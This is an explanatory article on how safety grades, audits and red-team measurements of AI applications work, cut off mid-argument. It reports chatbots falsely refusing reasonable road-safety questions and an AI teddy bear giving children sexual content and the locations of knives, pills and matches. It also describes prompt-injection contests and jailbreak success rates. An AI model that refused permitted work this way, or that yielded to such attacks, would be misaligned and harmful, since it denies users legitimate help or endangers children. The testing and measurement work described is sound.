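# Safety grades and independent audits for AI applications in use

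## What a safety grade for an AI application is

A safety grade for an AI application is an overall rating of how safely the application behaves in stated conditions. It uses a fixed scale, such as A to F, "poor" to "excellent", or 0 to 100. An application here means the product a person uses, such as a chatbot, a chatbot's mode for teenagers, a tool that helps doctors write up their notes, or an agent (a program that carries out tasks such as editing files or booking travel). Most of these products now contain a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that writes a reply to whatever it receives. Graders look for hazards, each a kind of harm, such as missing a user's mention of suicide or leaking personal data.

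Cars, company accounts and food all go through some outside checking. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less of it. Much of what the public knows about the safety of these systems comes from the companies that sell them.

### Model, application and company

People rate three different things under the name of AI safety, and a good result for one does not carry over to the others.

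The model is the trained program on its own. Its developers usually test it before anyone has built a product on it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tested its family of openly available models on the same 88 English safety tasks, collected 16,458 answers from each model, and used another company's model to mark them. It also ran 311 tasks with the model working as an agent with a standard set of tools. Results like these help a software firm choose a model, but they cannot cover the homework app that the firm later builds on it.

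An application combines a model with standing instructions that the user never sees, filters, searchable documents, tools, settings, and a screen or voice interface. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which changes such as extra training on harmless data, document search and small edits to the standing instructions made a model less safe. The team, from Singapore's government technology agency, tests the finished chatbot by sending it what a user might type and reading its replies.

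A company rating assesses how an organisation behaves, including how well it guards its models against theft, who decides on a release, and what staff do with systems that the public never sees. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at whole companies because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. But a careful company can still ship a bad product, so a parent choosing a chatbot needs information about the chatbot itself.

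An answer that is acceptable in one application can be a safety failure in another that runs on the same model. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of talking toys in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy that ran by default on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. OpenAI also used GPT-4o in its chatbot, ChatGPT, which it says is not for children under 13. A frank answer from ChatGPT to an adult's question about sexual practices is not a safety failure, but the same answer from a teddy bear is, because the listener may be a child. Kumma gave the testers such answers in conversations of up to an hour, and brought up sexual themes they had not mentioned. It also told them where in a house to find knives, pills and matches.

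Curio's stuffed rocket, another toy in the same tests, mostly changed the subject or referred the child to an adult. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, but PIRG could not determine which model the toy used, so the comparison does not prove that better filters made the difference. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their chatbots, but those limits seemingly don't apply when an outside developer builds a product on the same technology, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, which cited PIRG's follow-up work.

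Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that safety depends on the setting in which a model is used. A phishing email reads like any other email, and the harm comes from the linked web page, which the model has no access to. Changing the model can't prevent this unless it refuses to write emails. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some protections do belong in the model, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful in any setting. The two positions are compatible. Safety engineers have long judged machines in their setting, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and the testing of general-purpose models "upstream". A grade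 for an application is a downstream judgement. Upstream tests are useful evidence for it but can't replace assessing the application in its setting.

### The parts of a test

Every test of a chatbot has four parts: a prompt, a response, a standard and a judge. For a small experiment from July 2026, reported in *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote a prompt of about 120 words in which a distressed person describes a quarrel that turned physical and left them hurt. They gave it to Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, thirty times each by keyboard and thirty times each by voice, and kept every response. One of their standards was whether the response told the person outright to get medical care. "You should get that looked at" counted, but a question about whether the person needed a doctor did not. Three of the researchers were the judges. Two read each response separately,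 and the third re-read a sample.

When the message arrived as text, each of the four products gave the medical advice 30 times out of 30. When it arrived as speech, Claude and Gemini each gave it 25 times, GPT 21 times and Grok 10. The researchers counted how often each product gave the advice but did not assign passes or fails, and one story about one injury is not enough to judge any of these products. The difference does show that a result from typed messages may not hold for a user who speaks.

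Each part can go wrong. A vague prompt may not test for the hazard, and a loose standard passes poor answers. Large tests generate too many replies for people to read, so the judge is often another language model. Goh and colleagues advise testers to check that judge against human readers before relying on its marks.

In the spoken tests, the same script passed on some runs and failed on others, which surprises people used to ordinary software. A language model works out a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and most products then pick among the likely ones partly at random. One different word early on can change the rest of the reply. Ten people recorded the spoken message, so differences between voices may also explain some of the variation. PIRG's testers likewise found that the toys did not always give the same answer to the same question. A single pass is therefore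 weak evidence that a product meets the standard, so testers repeat their prompts and report a failure rate, the share of tests in which the product broke the standard.

An application can also make the opposite error, a false refusal, by turning down a harmless request, as when a biology tutor will not explain how insulin works because the question sounds medical. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a model that lacks context to make both kinds of mistake. Whether a refusal is false depends on the product. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner may want it to avoid the subject of self-harm altogether, even when its reply would be kind and safe. A product that refused everything would get a perfect score on most safety tests but be useless, so Goh and colleagues insist on measuring usefulness separately.

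### Tests, benchmarks, audits and certificates

Much of the vocabulary of safety grading is older than chatbots. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for such terms, defines testing as using a set procedure to find out one or more of a thing's characteristics. Asking the bear where the knives are and marking its answer by a written rule is a test under that definition.

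A benchmark is a fixed set of tests with fixed scoring, run the same way on many systems so that people can compare the results. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, maintains one called AILuminate, whose official test has 12,000 secret prompts per language, covering twelve hazards. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, so AILuminate could not have caught what the bear did after half an hour. To turn benchmark scores into grades, someone has to decide which scores count as a B. MLCommons also does this, by comparing each system with a reference system.

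An audit is a structured check of stated claims against a standard, ending in a reasoned report. ISO/IEC requires the auditor to have the requirements before starting. The evidence may include test results, records, interviews and an inspection of the system's inner workings. An auditor could read a company's files to check its claim that it tests every update for self-harm risks, without entering any prompts.

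A certificate is an outside body's statement that a product has met specified requirements. Unlike a grade, it has no levels. ISO/IEC calls such a statement a "declaration" when the maker issues it about its own product. Neither is a legal guarantee.

The last term, assurance level, describes the audit rather than the product. It is how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves, given what the auditor could see and what they had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four such levels for leading AI developers. A product can earn a poor grade with high assurance or, more worryingly, an excellent grade with hardly any assurance.

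### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC also sorts evaluations by who carries them out. In a first-party evaluation, the maker or someone under its control checks the product. In a second-party evaluation, the checker is someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer. In a third-party evaluation, the checker is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product.

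These definitions differ from everyday usage in two ways. An outside consultant whom the maker hires and directs does first-party work. The standard also lists consumer groups and regulators as second parties because they represent users, so PIRG's toy tests are second-party work, though most journalists would call them third-party.

AI companies use the phrase even more loosely. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, counts outside experts' help with a developer's own internal testing as a "third-party assessment". ISO/IEC would call that work first-party if the developer controls it. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes its ratings of products for children as independent and third-party, but also discloses that some of the makers it rates help fund the institute that produces the ratings. This funding does not make the ratings wrong, but readers cannot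 judge how free the evaluator was from the label alone.

### What a grade claims

Anyone who publishes a safety grade makes a claim with four parts: which version of the product they graded, which hazards they looked for, what conditions they tested under, and how sure they are of the result. If a shop had printed a "B" on Kumma's box in November 2025, for example, it would have been making a claim about all four.

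It would already be unclear which version the grade covered. Owners could switch the bear to a different model through a web page, and PIRG got its detailed account of how to light a match when the bear was running on Mistral Large, not GPT-4o. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI then suspended FoloToy. Without access to GPT-4o, the bear has to run on another model, which a B earned with GPT-4o would not cover. Chatbots change more often than toys and with less notice, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks.

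A single letter grade for the toy Kumma would combine opposite results on two hazards, audio recording and sexual content. Kumma recorded sound only while someone held down a button in its paw, which PIRG considers the safest way for a toy to listen. But on sexual content, it was the worst of the three toys that PIRG could fully test. A parent who cares about only one of these hazards couldn't tell from the combined grade how Kumma did on it.

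The conditions of use matter at least as much. In short exchanges, the bear tended to give a little information and then steer away from adult topics, but in long ones its safeguards collapsed. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found more generally that a model's safety on the first turn does not reliably predict its behaviour later on. A product may also need different grades for typing and talking, for children's and adults' accounts, and for ordinary users and people trying to break it.

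A letter grade alone also doesn't show how confident the grader is. Grok gave the medical advice in 10 of 30 spoken runs, but with so few runs, the true rate for that one story could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 51 per cent. Even an application that passes all 30 runs could have a true pass rate of about 89 per cent. PIRG acknowledged that it had only a sample of what the toys might say.

A grader who answered all four questions might write this about an invented product: "Version 3.1 gets a B for self-harm and sexual content. We tested it from 2 to 9 March on a teen account, in typed English, with conversations of up to 40 turns. A program that agreed with clinicians 94 per cent of the time marked 600 conversations and found six failures." This is less catchy than a letter alone, but it lets a family whose daughter talks to the app in Spanish see that the test didn't cover how she uses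 it.

### Who relies on grades

Parents need to know what age a grade applies to and what settings it assumes. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* gives its advice by age, recommending no AI toys for children five and under and caution for those six to twelve. More than eight in ten of the parents it surveyed worried about toys collecting personal information, a concern that a grade for conversation alone would not address.

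Buyers such as schools, hospitals and firms need to know whether the evaluator tested the set-up they are about to install, and whether the tests covered the harms that matter in their work. In an example from Goh and colleagues, a maker of aircraft parts may care little about hateful language but a great deal about false technical answers. Insurers want failure rates in a standard form so they can price the risk. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have excluded AI-related harm from their policies because they lack good data.

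Regulators and lawmakers need evidence that they can check and that will hold up if the company disputes it. US senators have already cited outside tests of AI teddy bears in pressing the federal government to act (Senator Duckworth's office, 2026). The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) told legislators that independent, verifiable safety testing of commercial chatbots is lacking, and that they would have to weigh the risk of acting on untested policies against the risk of waiting.

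## Test coverage and how many tests are enough

A safety grade can rest only on situations that somebody has tried. Test coverage is the documented share of hazards, users, languages, features and settings that the tests reached. A simple way to document it is a table with a row for each hazard and columns for user groups, languages, features, conversation length, account settings and product version. Each cell gives the number of tests. For an invented homework chatbot, three of the rows might look like this:

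| Hazard | User groups | Languages | Features | Conversation length | Account settings | Product version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed mention of suicide | Teens 300, adults 0 | English 300, Spanish 0 | Typing 250, voice 50 | One message 300, 40 turns 0 | Teen mode on 300, off 0 | 3.1: 300, 3.2: 0 |
| Leak of personal data | Teens 40, adults 60 | English 100, Spanish 0 | Typing 100, voice 0 | One message 100, 40 turns 0 | Teen mode on 40, off 60 | 3.1: 100, 3.2: 0 |
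| Help with buying drugs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the chatbot passed everything, its maker could truthfully advertise 400 tests with no failures. A school that bought it on that basis would not know that the tests included no Spanish, long conversations or questions about drugs, or that nobody had tested version 3.2, which its pupils now use.

An empty cell means the result is unknown, and a neighboring cell can't reliably fill it. A chatbot that behaves well in typed English may behave badly in spoken English. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, for example, Grok's typed results were a very poor predictor of its spoken results.

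Even a row without zeros can hide gaps, because each column counts the same tests. Fifty tests in Spanish and fifty by voice may include none in spoken Spanish. If the table lists every combination separately, a product with 12 hazards, three age groups, four languages, three features, two conversation lengths and two account settings needs 1,728 entries. Testing each combination 300 times would take 518,400 tests for one version of the product. A program can send that many prompts, but writing sensible ones for every combination and marking the replies is much harder. Testers therefore have to choose the combinations where a failure would do most harm or where most people use the product, and leave the others visibly blank in the table.

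Developers and outside evaluators tend to leave different gaps in test coverage. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 183 evaluations published after release. The developers' reporting was sparse, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more fully, but only the developers could report with authority on matters such as the source of the training data. The study did not cover finished applications.

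### Tests that never reached the model

A large number of tests can cover very little. *Our AI Passed Every Safety Test. We Still Had a Massive Problem* (2026) describes a small example from the software firm Tkxel, which built an assistant that takes catering orders for company events. The assistant passed all eight attack tests written by the firm's engineers, including one that tried to extract its hidden instructions, one that gave it a dummy credit card number, and one that asked whether it was a human member of staff.

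But the assistant began every conversation with a fixed welcome message about catering, which ordinary software displayed without using the language model. Seven of the eight attacks arrived at that point, so those seven tests showed only that the welcome message did not repeat a credit card number.

This is one firm's own account, published on a site that sells AI engineering, and no outsider has confirmed it. But the mistake is easy to check for, because a tester who had read the eight replies would have seen the same sentence seven times.

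Tkxel also found a gap in its version column. Its system saved the safety results for every new build, but the program that checked for changes between builds compared only the quality of the menu suggestions. When the engineers gave that program a build that resisted an attack, followed by one that did not, it reported no changes.

The remaining attack did reach the model, but it ran only once. If an attack succeeds one time in 20, a single run misses the flaw 95 per cent of the time. The firm now runs each attack at least three times and counts the test as failed if any run fails. Three runs would still miss such a flaw 86 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of catching it requires 59 runs.

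### The rule of three

The figure of 59 comes from a calculation that applies to any clean set of results. Suppose an application fails a fraction p of the time. Its chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. After a clean run, a tester wants to know how high p could be before such a run would have been a fluke. If a fluke means something with a chance of less than 5 per cent, the limit is where

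(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a product passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 tests, the bound is 1 per cent. As a check, a product with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would pass all 300 tests about 4.9 per cent of the time.

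| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in a million such conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The bound is an upper limit, so the true failure rate after 300 clean tests may well be zero, but the tests cannot rule out 10,000 failures in a million conversations. Whether that is good enough depends on the hazard. A catering firm could tolerate 10,000 odd menus, but 300 tests are far too few if the failures are missed mentions of suicide. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

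The last column of the table applies only to conversations like the ones in the test. For example, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51 per cent of American conversations in the Claude app were about elections or voting. A million such conversations would include about 5,100 about elections or voting. If Claude had passed 300 tests on voting questions, the ceiling would be 51 bad conversations about voting in the million, not 10,000.

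Testers can't rely on a random sample of real conversations because some hazards are too rare. In the same figures, requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a sample of 250,000 would put only about five in the cell for election abuse. Testers therefore write prompts aimed at particular hazards.

The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure and that users do not keep trying until something works. Neither assumption is safe when someone is attacking the product.

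### Why near-duplicates count for less

The rule of three requires independent tests, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Reworded prompts break this condition. A chatbot that refuses to help a 14-year-old buy vapes will probably refuse again if the tester changes "buy" to "get", so the second prompt adds little evidence.

A Singaporean case study, *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* (2026), includes figures suitable for calculating the effect. The testing firm AIDX Tech examined a feature of the job site JobStreet that explains how well a candidate's profile fits a vacancy. AIDX created 100 fictional candidate profiles and 900 reworded versions of them to check for invented facts and inconsistent answers.

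Suppose, for illustration, that the feature had made no mistakes on the 1,000 profiles. If the tests were independent, the upper bound would be 0.3 per cent. If rewording a profile never changed the outcome, AIDX would in effect have run only 100 tests, and the bound would be 3 per cent. For cases in between, survey statisticians divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each item and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their results. With ten versions of each candidate's profile and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 profiles count as about 182 independent tests, and the bound is about 1.6 per cent.

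The tester cannot estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because every result is the same. A careful report therefore gives the number of distinct scenarios as well as the number of prompts. In the extreme case, running one prompt 300 times measures only how reliably the product handles that prompt, so the 1 per cent ceiling applies only to that prompt.

Near-duplicates are still useful for other purposes. AIDX used the reworded profiles to check whether the feature gave the same candidate the same advice each time. It also tested for bias by copying a profile and changing only a detail such as the candidate's race or gender. These copies have to be almost identical, or the tester couldn't tell what had caused a difference. AIDX made about 5,000 profiles for its bias tests, but it based them all on 10 to 15 fictional candidates in each of three industries (office work, information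 technology and hospitality), or 45 people at most. The results are decent evidence about whether race or gender changed the advice for those people, but much weaker evidence about a nurse or a lorry driver, who works outside those industries.

### What Singapore learned from testing applications

JobStreet took part in a "sandbox" that followed a 2025 pilot by the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up. Both schemes paired specialist testing firms with companies that had deployed AI. The participants had to test whole applications, which turned out to be quite different from testing models.

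One application in the pilot was an insurer's public chatbot that gave safe-driving advice drawn from a document of about 200 pages. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot*, the testing firm Verify AI could see only the chatbot's replies and did not know which model it used or what filters the insurer had added. The testers used 10,000 ordinary queries, 100,000 about driving matters that the document might not cover, and 50,000 attacks.

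The insurer's chatbot accepted at most 300 characters at a time and stopped answering after ten questions in a row. Such limits are part of the application, so an attack that needs a page of text might work on the model alone but would not fit in the chat box, and testing a 40-turn conversation would be pointless.

Many of the answers counted as errors in the tests were refusals, often of reasonable questions about road safety. A simple accuracy score would have hidden this. A chatbot that won't explain a safe following distance needs a different repair from one that gives the wrong distance, so false refusals should have their own row in the results. The chatbot also often invented facts, but the testers could not see which passages it had looked up, so it took them a long time to work out why an answer was wrong.

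The two projects suggest that sending prompts is now a small part of the expense of testing. Verify AI's staff spent about 38 hours on the insurer's chatbot, and the model fees for generating test cases came to less than £1,000. AIDX spent 40 working days on JobStreet, including 15 building the test data and 10 working out what input the feature accepted. The projects differed too much for a strict comparison. AIDX concluded that testers with a limited budget should concentrate on the most pressing risks rather than try to cover them all.

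That advice is sensible only if the testers list what they left out. AIDX did so for its bias tests, naming age, marital status and disability among the characteristics it had not covered. But the case study lists religion as both tested and untested. A coverage table would have prevented this contradiction. Until someone resolves it, a devout job-seeker can't use the case study to learn whether the feature treats people like her fairly.

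Both firms tested separate copies of the applications, not the live products. This is normal and prudent, but the version column should record it, because a copy can differ from what the public uses.

### China's minimum numbers

Singapore's testers chose how many tests to run, whereas China has a national standard that sets minimums. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, grew out of a February 2024 technical document, TC260-003, and took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks it as a recommended standard, but Tech Jack Solutions, which publishes compliance guides, points out that such standards become obligations in practice once regulators rely on them, as they do when companies register a generative AI service.

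The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values". These include subverting state power and harming the national image, but also obscenity and promoting terrorism. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 include breaches of privacy, copyright infringement and danger to a person's physical or mental health. A pass therefore partly measures political compliance, which a foreign buyer might not want to count as safety.

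The main text sets one pass mark for the answers. At least 90 per cent of a sample must be free of all 31 risks. An appendix, marked "for reference", gives minimums for the questions:

- The main bank has at least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 or more for each of the others.
- A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and a third has at least 500 that it should not refuse.
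- All three banks cover every language the service supports and every kind of output, such as text, images, audio and video. The provider updates them at least once a month.

Tech Jack Solutions says the 90 per cent test uses a sample of 1,000 questions, and that the model must also correctly refuse 95 per cent of 300 questions from the refusal bank.

A provider that follows the appendix can't skip a whole row or language, and can't pass by refusing everything. Monthly updates also make it harder to pass by training a model on old questions.

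The weakness is that 90 per cent is an average over all the risks together. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk with the minimum of 20 makes up 1 per cent. A service could fail all 20 and still score 99 per cent. Danger to a person's physical or mental health, the risk that parents might care about most, is one of those with a minimum of 20. If a service passed all 20, its failure rate on that risk could still be as high as about 14 per cent. (The rule of three gives 15 per cent, but it is slightly too high for such small numbers.)

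The 2,000 questions are also spread thinly, with only about eight for each combination of risk, language and output if a service works in two languages and produces text, images, audio and video, which makes 248 combinations. China's standard is firmer than anything the Singaporean testers had to meet, but meeting its numbers alone doesn't ensure that the tests can detect a rare failure.

The 90 per cent pass mark applies to the model's output before any further processing, which limits its use for grading an application. It leaves out the filters that the service puts between the model and the user. The Standardization Administration of China covers those in separate requirements, which include systems that detect harmful input and staff who monitor the service.

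### Does a test through the developer interface cover the app?

Most of the public uses a chatbot through an app or a website. Testers like the developer interface, or API, that software firms use, because it lets programs send prompts directly to the model. Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, explains in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that apps are hard to test at scale because they have sign-up steps and defences against automated use. But he warns that tests through the API often leave out the app's standing instructions, filters, crisis features, memory and parental controls, so the evaluators may have graded a product that no teenager has ever used.

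Test coverage was the central issue in a dispute before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on 151,872 answers from seven AI products. The prompts came from common Google searches and concerned 63 close races. In a sample from October, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a necessary step. On these questions, one in three of Claude's answers was outdated or inaccurate, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

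According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic was right in principle that a result from the developer interface doesn't count as a test of the app, however many answers it includes. But even if some safeguards may have been switched off, that doesn't show that the app did any better. The nonprofit's reply was the right sort, because the way to settle the matter is to ask the app the same questions.

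How much the reply proves depends on how many answers the testers compared and how large a gap they called "comparable". If they compared 100 answers from each interface, and about a third were wrong, a gap of up to 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 answers from each, that margin would shrink to about four points. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner did not say in their October release which interface they had used for which product. The one-in-three figure is good reason for voters to double-check what the Claude app tells them, but it's not a precise error rate for the app. The ranking of the products is even less reliable if the testers reached some through an app and others through a developer interface.

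The result still has some value where it applies. A firm that builds a voter-information service on Claude through the developer interface starts without the app's safeguards, so its users get only those the firm adds.

An app can give better answers than the interface, for example by looking up this year's deadlines on the web, or worse ones, for example by carrying over something misleading from an earlier conversation. Some testers therefore record the state of the account as a test condition. *AI and Elections* (2026), from the American nonprofit States United, tested the free version of ChatGPT, Google's AI in a private browsing session, and Google's AI again with a browsing history.

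The election tests also show that a large test can include few questions in a particular category. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner tested Spanish with only four questions, in three states, from September onwards. They still found a large gap between the languages. Of the Spanish answers about voting, 32 per cent were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent for the same questions in English. In a separate test of 2,400 prompts across ten states, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that four of six models failed on more than 40 per cent of the Spanish prompts.

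A tester with a limited budget can combine the two routes by running most of the prompts through the developer interface, then repeating a random few hundred of them in the app, on accounts set to the relevant age. If the two sets of results agree for a given hazard, the larger set is reasonable evidence about the app; otherwise, only the app results count. Torney's institute tests only through the app, with staff and child-safety experts holding the conversations on test accounts. He concedes that a researcher with a test account is not a teenager, and that the company may change the product during an assessment, which can take weeks.

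## What results under attack measure

Most of the tests described so far imitate an ordinary user. In an adversarial test, someone deliberately tries to make the application fail, for example by getting a homework chatbot to help a 14-year-old buy drugs. Testers call this work red teaming, and they usually sum up the outcome as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

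The division is easy, but testers disagree about what counts as one attempt. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that many published rates count goals, not attacks. A goal is one thing the attacker wants, such as instructions for a phishing site. If a tester sets n goals and allows K tries at each, the rate becomes

attack success rate at K tries = goals reached at least once ÷ n

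The same test can produce very different success rates, depending on what is counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people tried to hijack AI agents. Contestants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2 per cent of attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions. The most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave way in only 0.5 per cent of attempts. But contestants found at least one attack that worked on it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 per cent, so an advertisement and a competitor could truthfully quote very different figures for the same model.

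### The goals and the attacker

Some tests count answers to harmless requests as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that an earlier study had used to compare attacks. That study counted its models as failing on 31 to 52 per cent of them even without an attack, but the requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps. Ten others were about political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that answering one of these ten would clearly break OpenAI's rules, answering seven might, and answering two would not. A chatbot that answered all ten would be counted as failing on every one.

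Attackers vary even more than goals. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some used members of the public, while others used licensed professionals or security specialists. Some gave the attackers thirty minutes and others gave them two weeks, and the rewards ranged from fixed pay to prize money.

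The team then used a program as the attacker, changed only its written instructions, and collected 20,812 usable results from five models. The attacker succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when its instructions included worked examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. The instructions came from only five templates, so other differences between the templates may explain part of that gap. The researchers had firmer control over how precisely the instructions named the harm. On GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded model, the attacker succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when told to seek "physical harm" in general, but 5.3 per cent when told exactly which harm to seek, because the precise requests led to more refusals.

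Knowing more also helps attackers. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know so much, so the researchers treat the contest's success rates as an upper bound. The bound applies only to single-turn attacks, because contestants could not follow up within a conversation.

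A product that holds off one attacker may do badly against another. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) gives an extreme example from a simulation in which programs defend a computer network. One defender scored −136 against the standard attacker and −843 against a different one. Three published rankings of such defenders used only the standard attacker.

### A hundred tries at 1 per cent

Suppose each try at a goal has a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance that one try fails is 0.99, and the chance that 100 independent tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The attacker therefore has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once:

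1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

| Tries at 1% each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The last row applies the rule of three from the attacker's side. By contrast, a chatbot that locks an account after ten suspicious messages limits this attacker's chance of success to about 10 per cent, unless he can open more accounts.

The calculation assumes that every goal is equally hard. If goals differ, 63 per cent is too high. Suppose each try succeeds 10 per cent of the time for one goal in ten and never for the other nine. The average success rate is still 1 per cent per try, but after 100 tries the attacker will have reached about 10 per cent of the goals, and more tries will hardly raise that share.

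The contest results suggest that real attack goals vary this much in difficulty. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, an average of about 320 per scenario. If every attempt had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, they would be expected to break about 30 of the 37 scenarios. They broke 13. Contestants didn't spread their attempts evenly across the scenarios, which may account for some of the shortfall.

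The calculation also assumes that attackers learn nothing from earlier tries. If they learn, 63 per cent is too low. An attacker whose chance of success per try rises from 1 to 2 per cent after the first 50 tries has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding within 100. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that, in automated experiments, attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked about 13 percentage points more often than those that most resembled an earlier failure.

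*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each goal its own chance of success, since some goals are easier to achieve than others. The tester makes a few tries at every goal, estimates how widely the chances vary, and projects the success rate for a larger number of tries. This is much better than raising 0.99 to a power, but it doesn't account for an attacker who learns from earlier tries.

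### When the judge is wrong

The discussion so far has assumed that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a product truly fails in 1 per cent of tests, and the judge catches 90 per cent of failures but wrongly flags 2 per cent of good answers. In 10,000 answers, the judge catches 90 of the 100 failures and also flags 198 of the 9,900 good answers. More than two-thirds of the 288 flagged answers are therefore false alarms, and the tester reports a failure rate of about 2.9 per cent, almost three times the true rate.

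In general, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) sets out,

measured rate = false-alarm rate + (catch rate − false-alarm rate) × true rate

Rearranging this gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

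Here it gives (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the true 1 per cent.

To use the correction, the tester has to estimate how often the judge errs by having people mark a sample of the same answers. When failures are rare, a small sample isn't enough. If people mark 200 answers as good and the judge flags four of them, the best estimate of its false-alarm rate is 2 per cent, but the real rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 5 per cent. The corrected failure rate could then be anything from zero to about 2 per cent. Errors in the estimated catch rate affect the corrected rate much less in this example, so the tester should have people mark mostly good answers.

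The tester also needs a separate sample for each product. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used AI judges to compare two models on exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's marking scored 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guesswork. Fiedler found that applying a correction based on one model's answers to both models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

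False alarms also build up with repeated tries. If the judge wrongly flags 2 per cent of answers at random and the tester allows 100 tries per goal, a product that never fails will still have a measured attack success rate of 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 per cent.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 6,642 responses to attacks and found that the judges did little better than chance. The judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so adding more judges is not a reliable remedy. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack could make up to 10,000 tries per goal, and each try gave the judge another chance to err.

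The human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. Plain refusals, which are the easiest to classify, were mostly missing, so the judges would probably score better on a complete set of answers. But testers count flagged responses as successful attacks, so the result still casts doubt on any attack success rate published without checking them.

### When two rates can be compared

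Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

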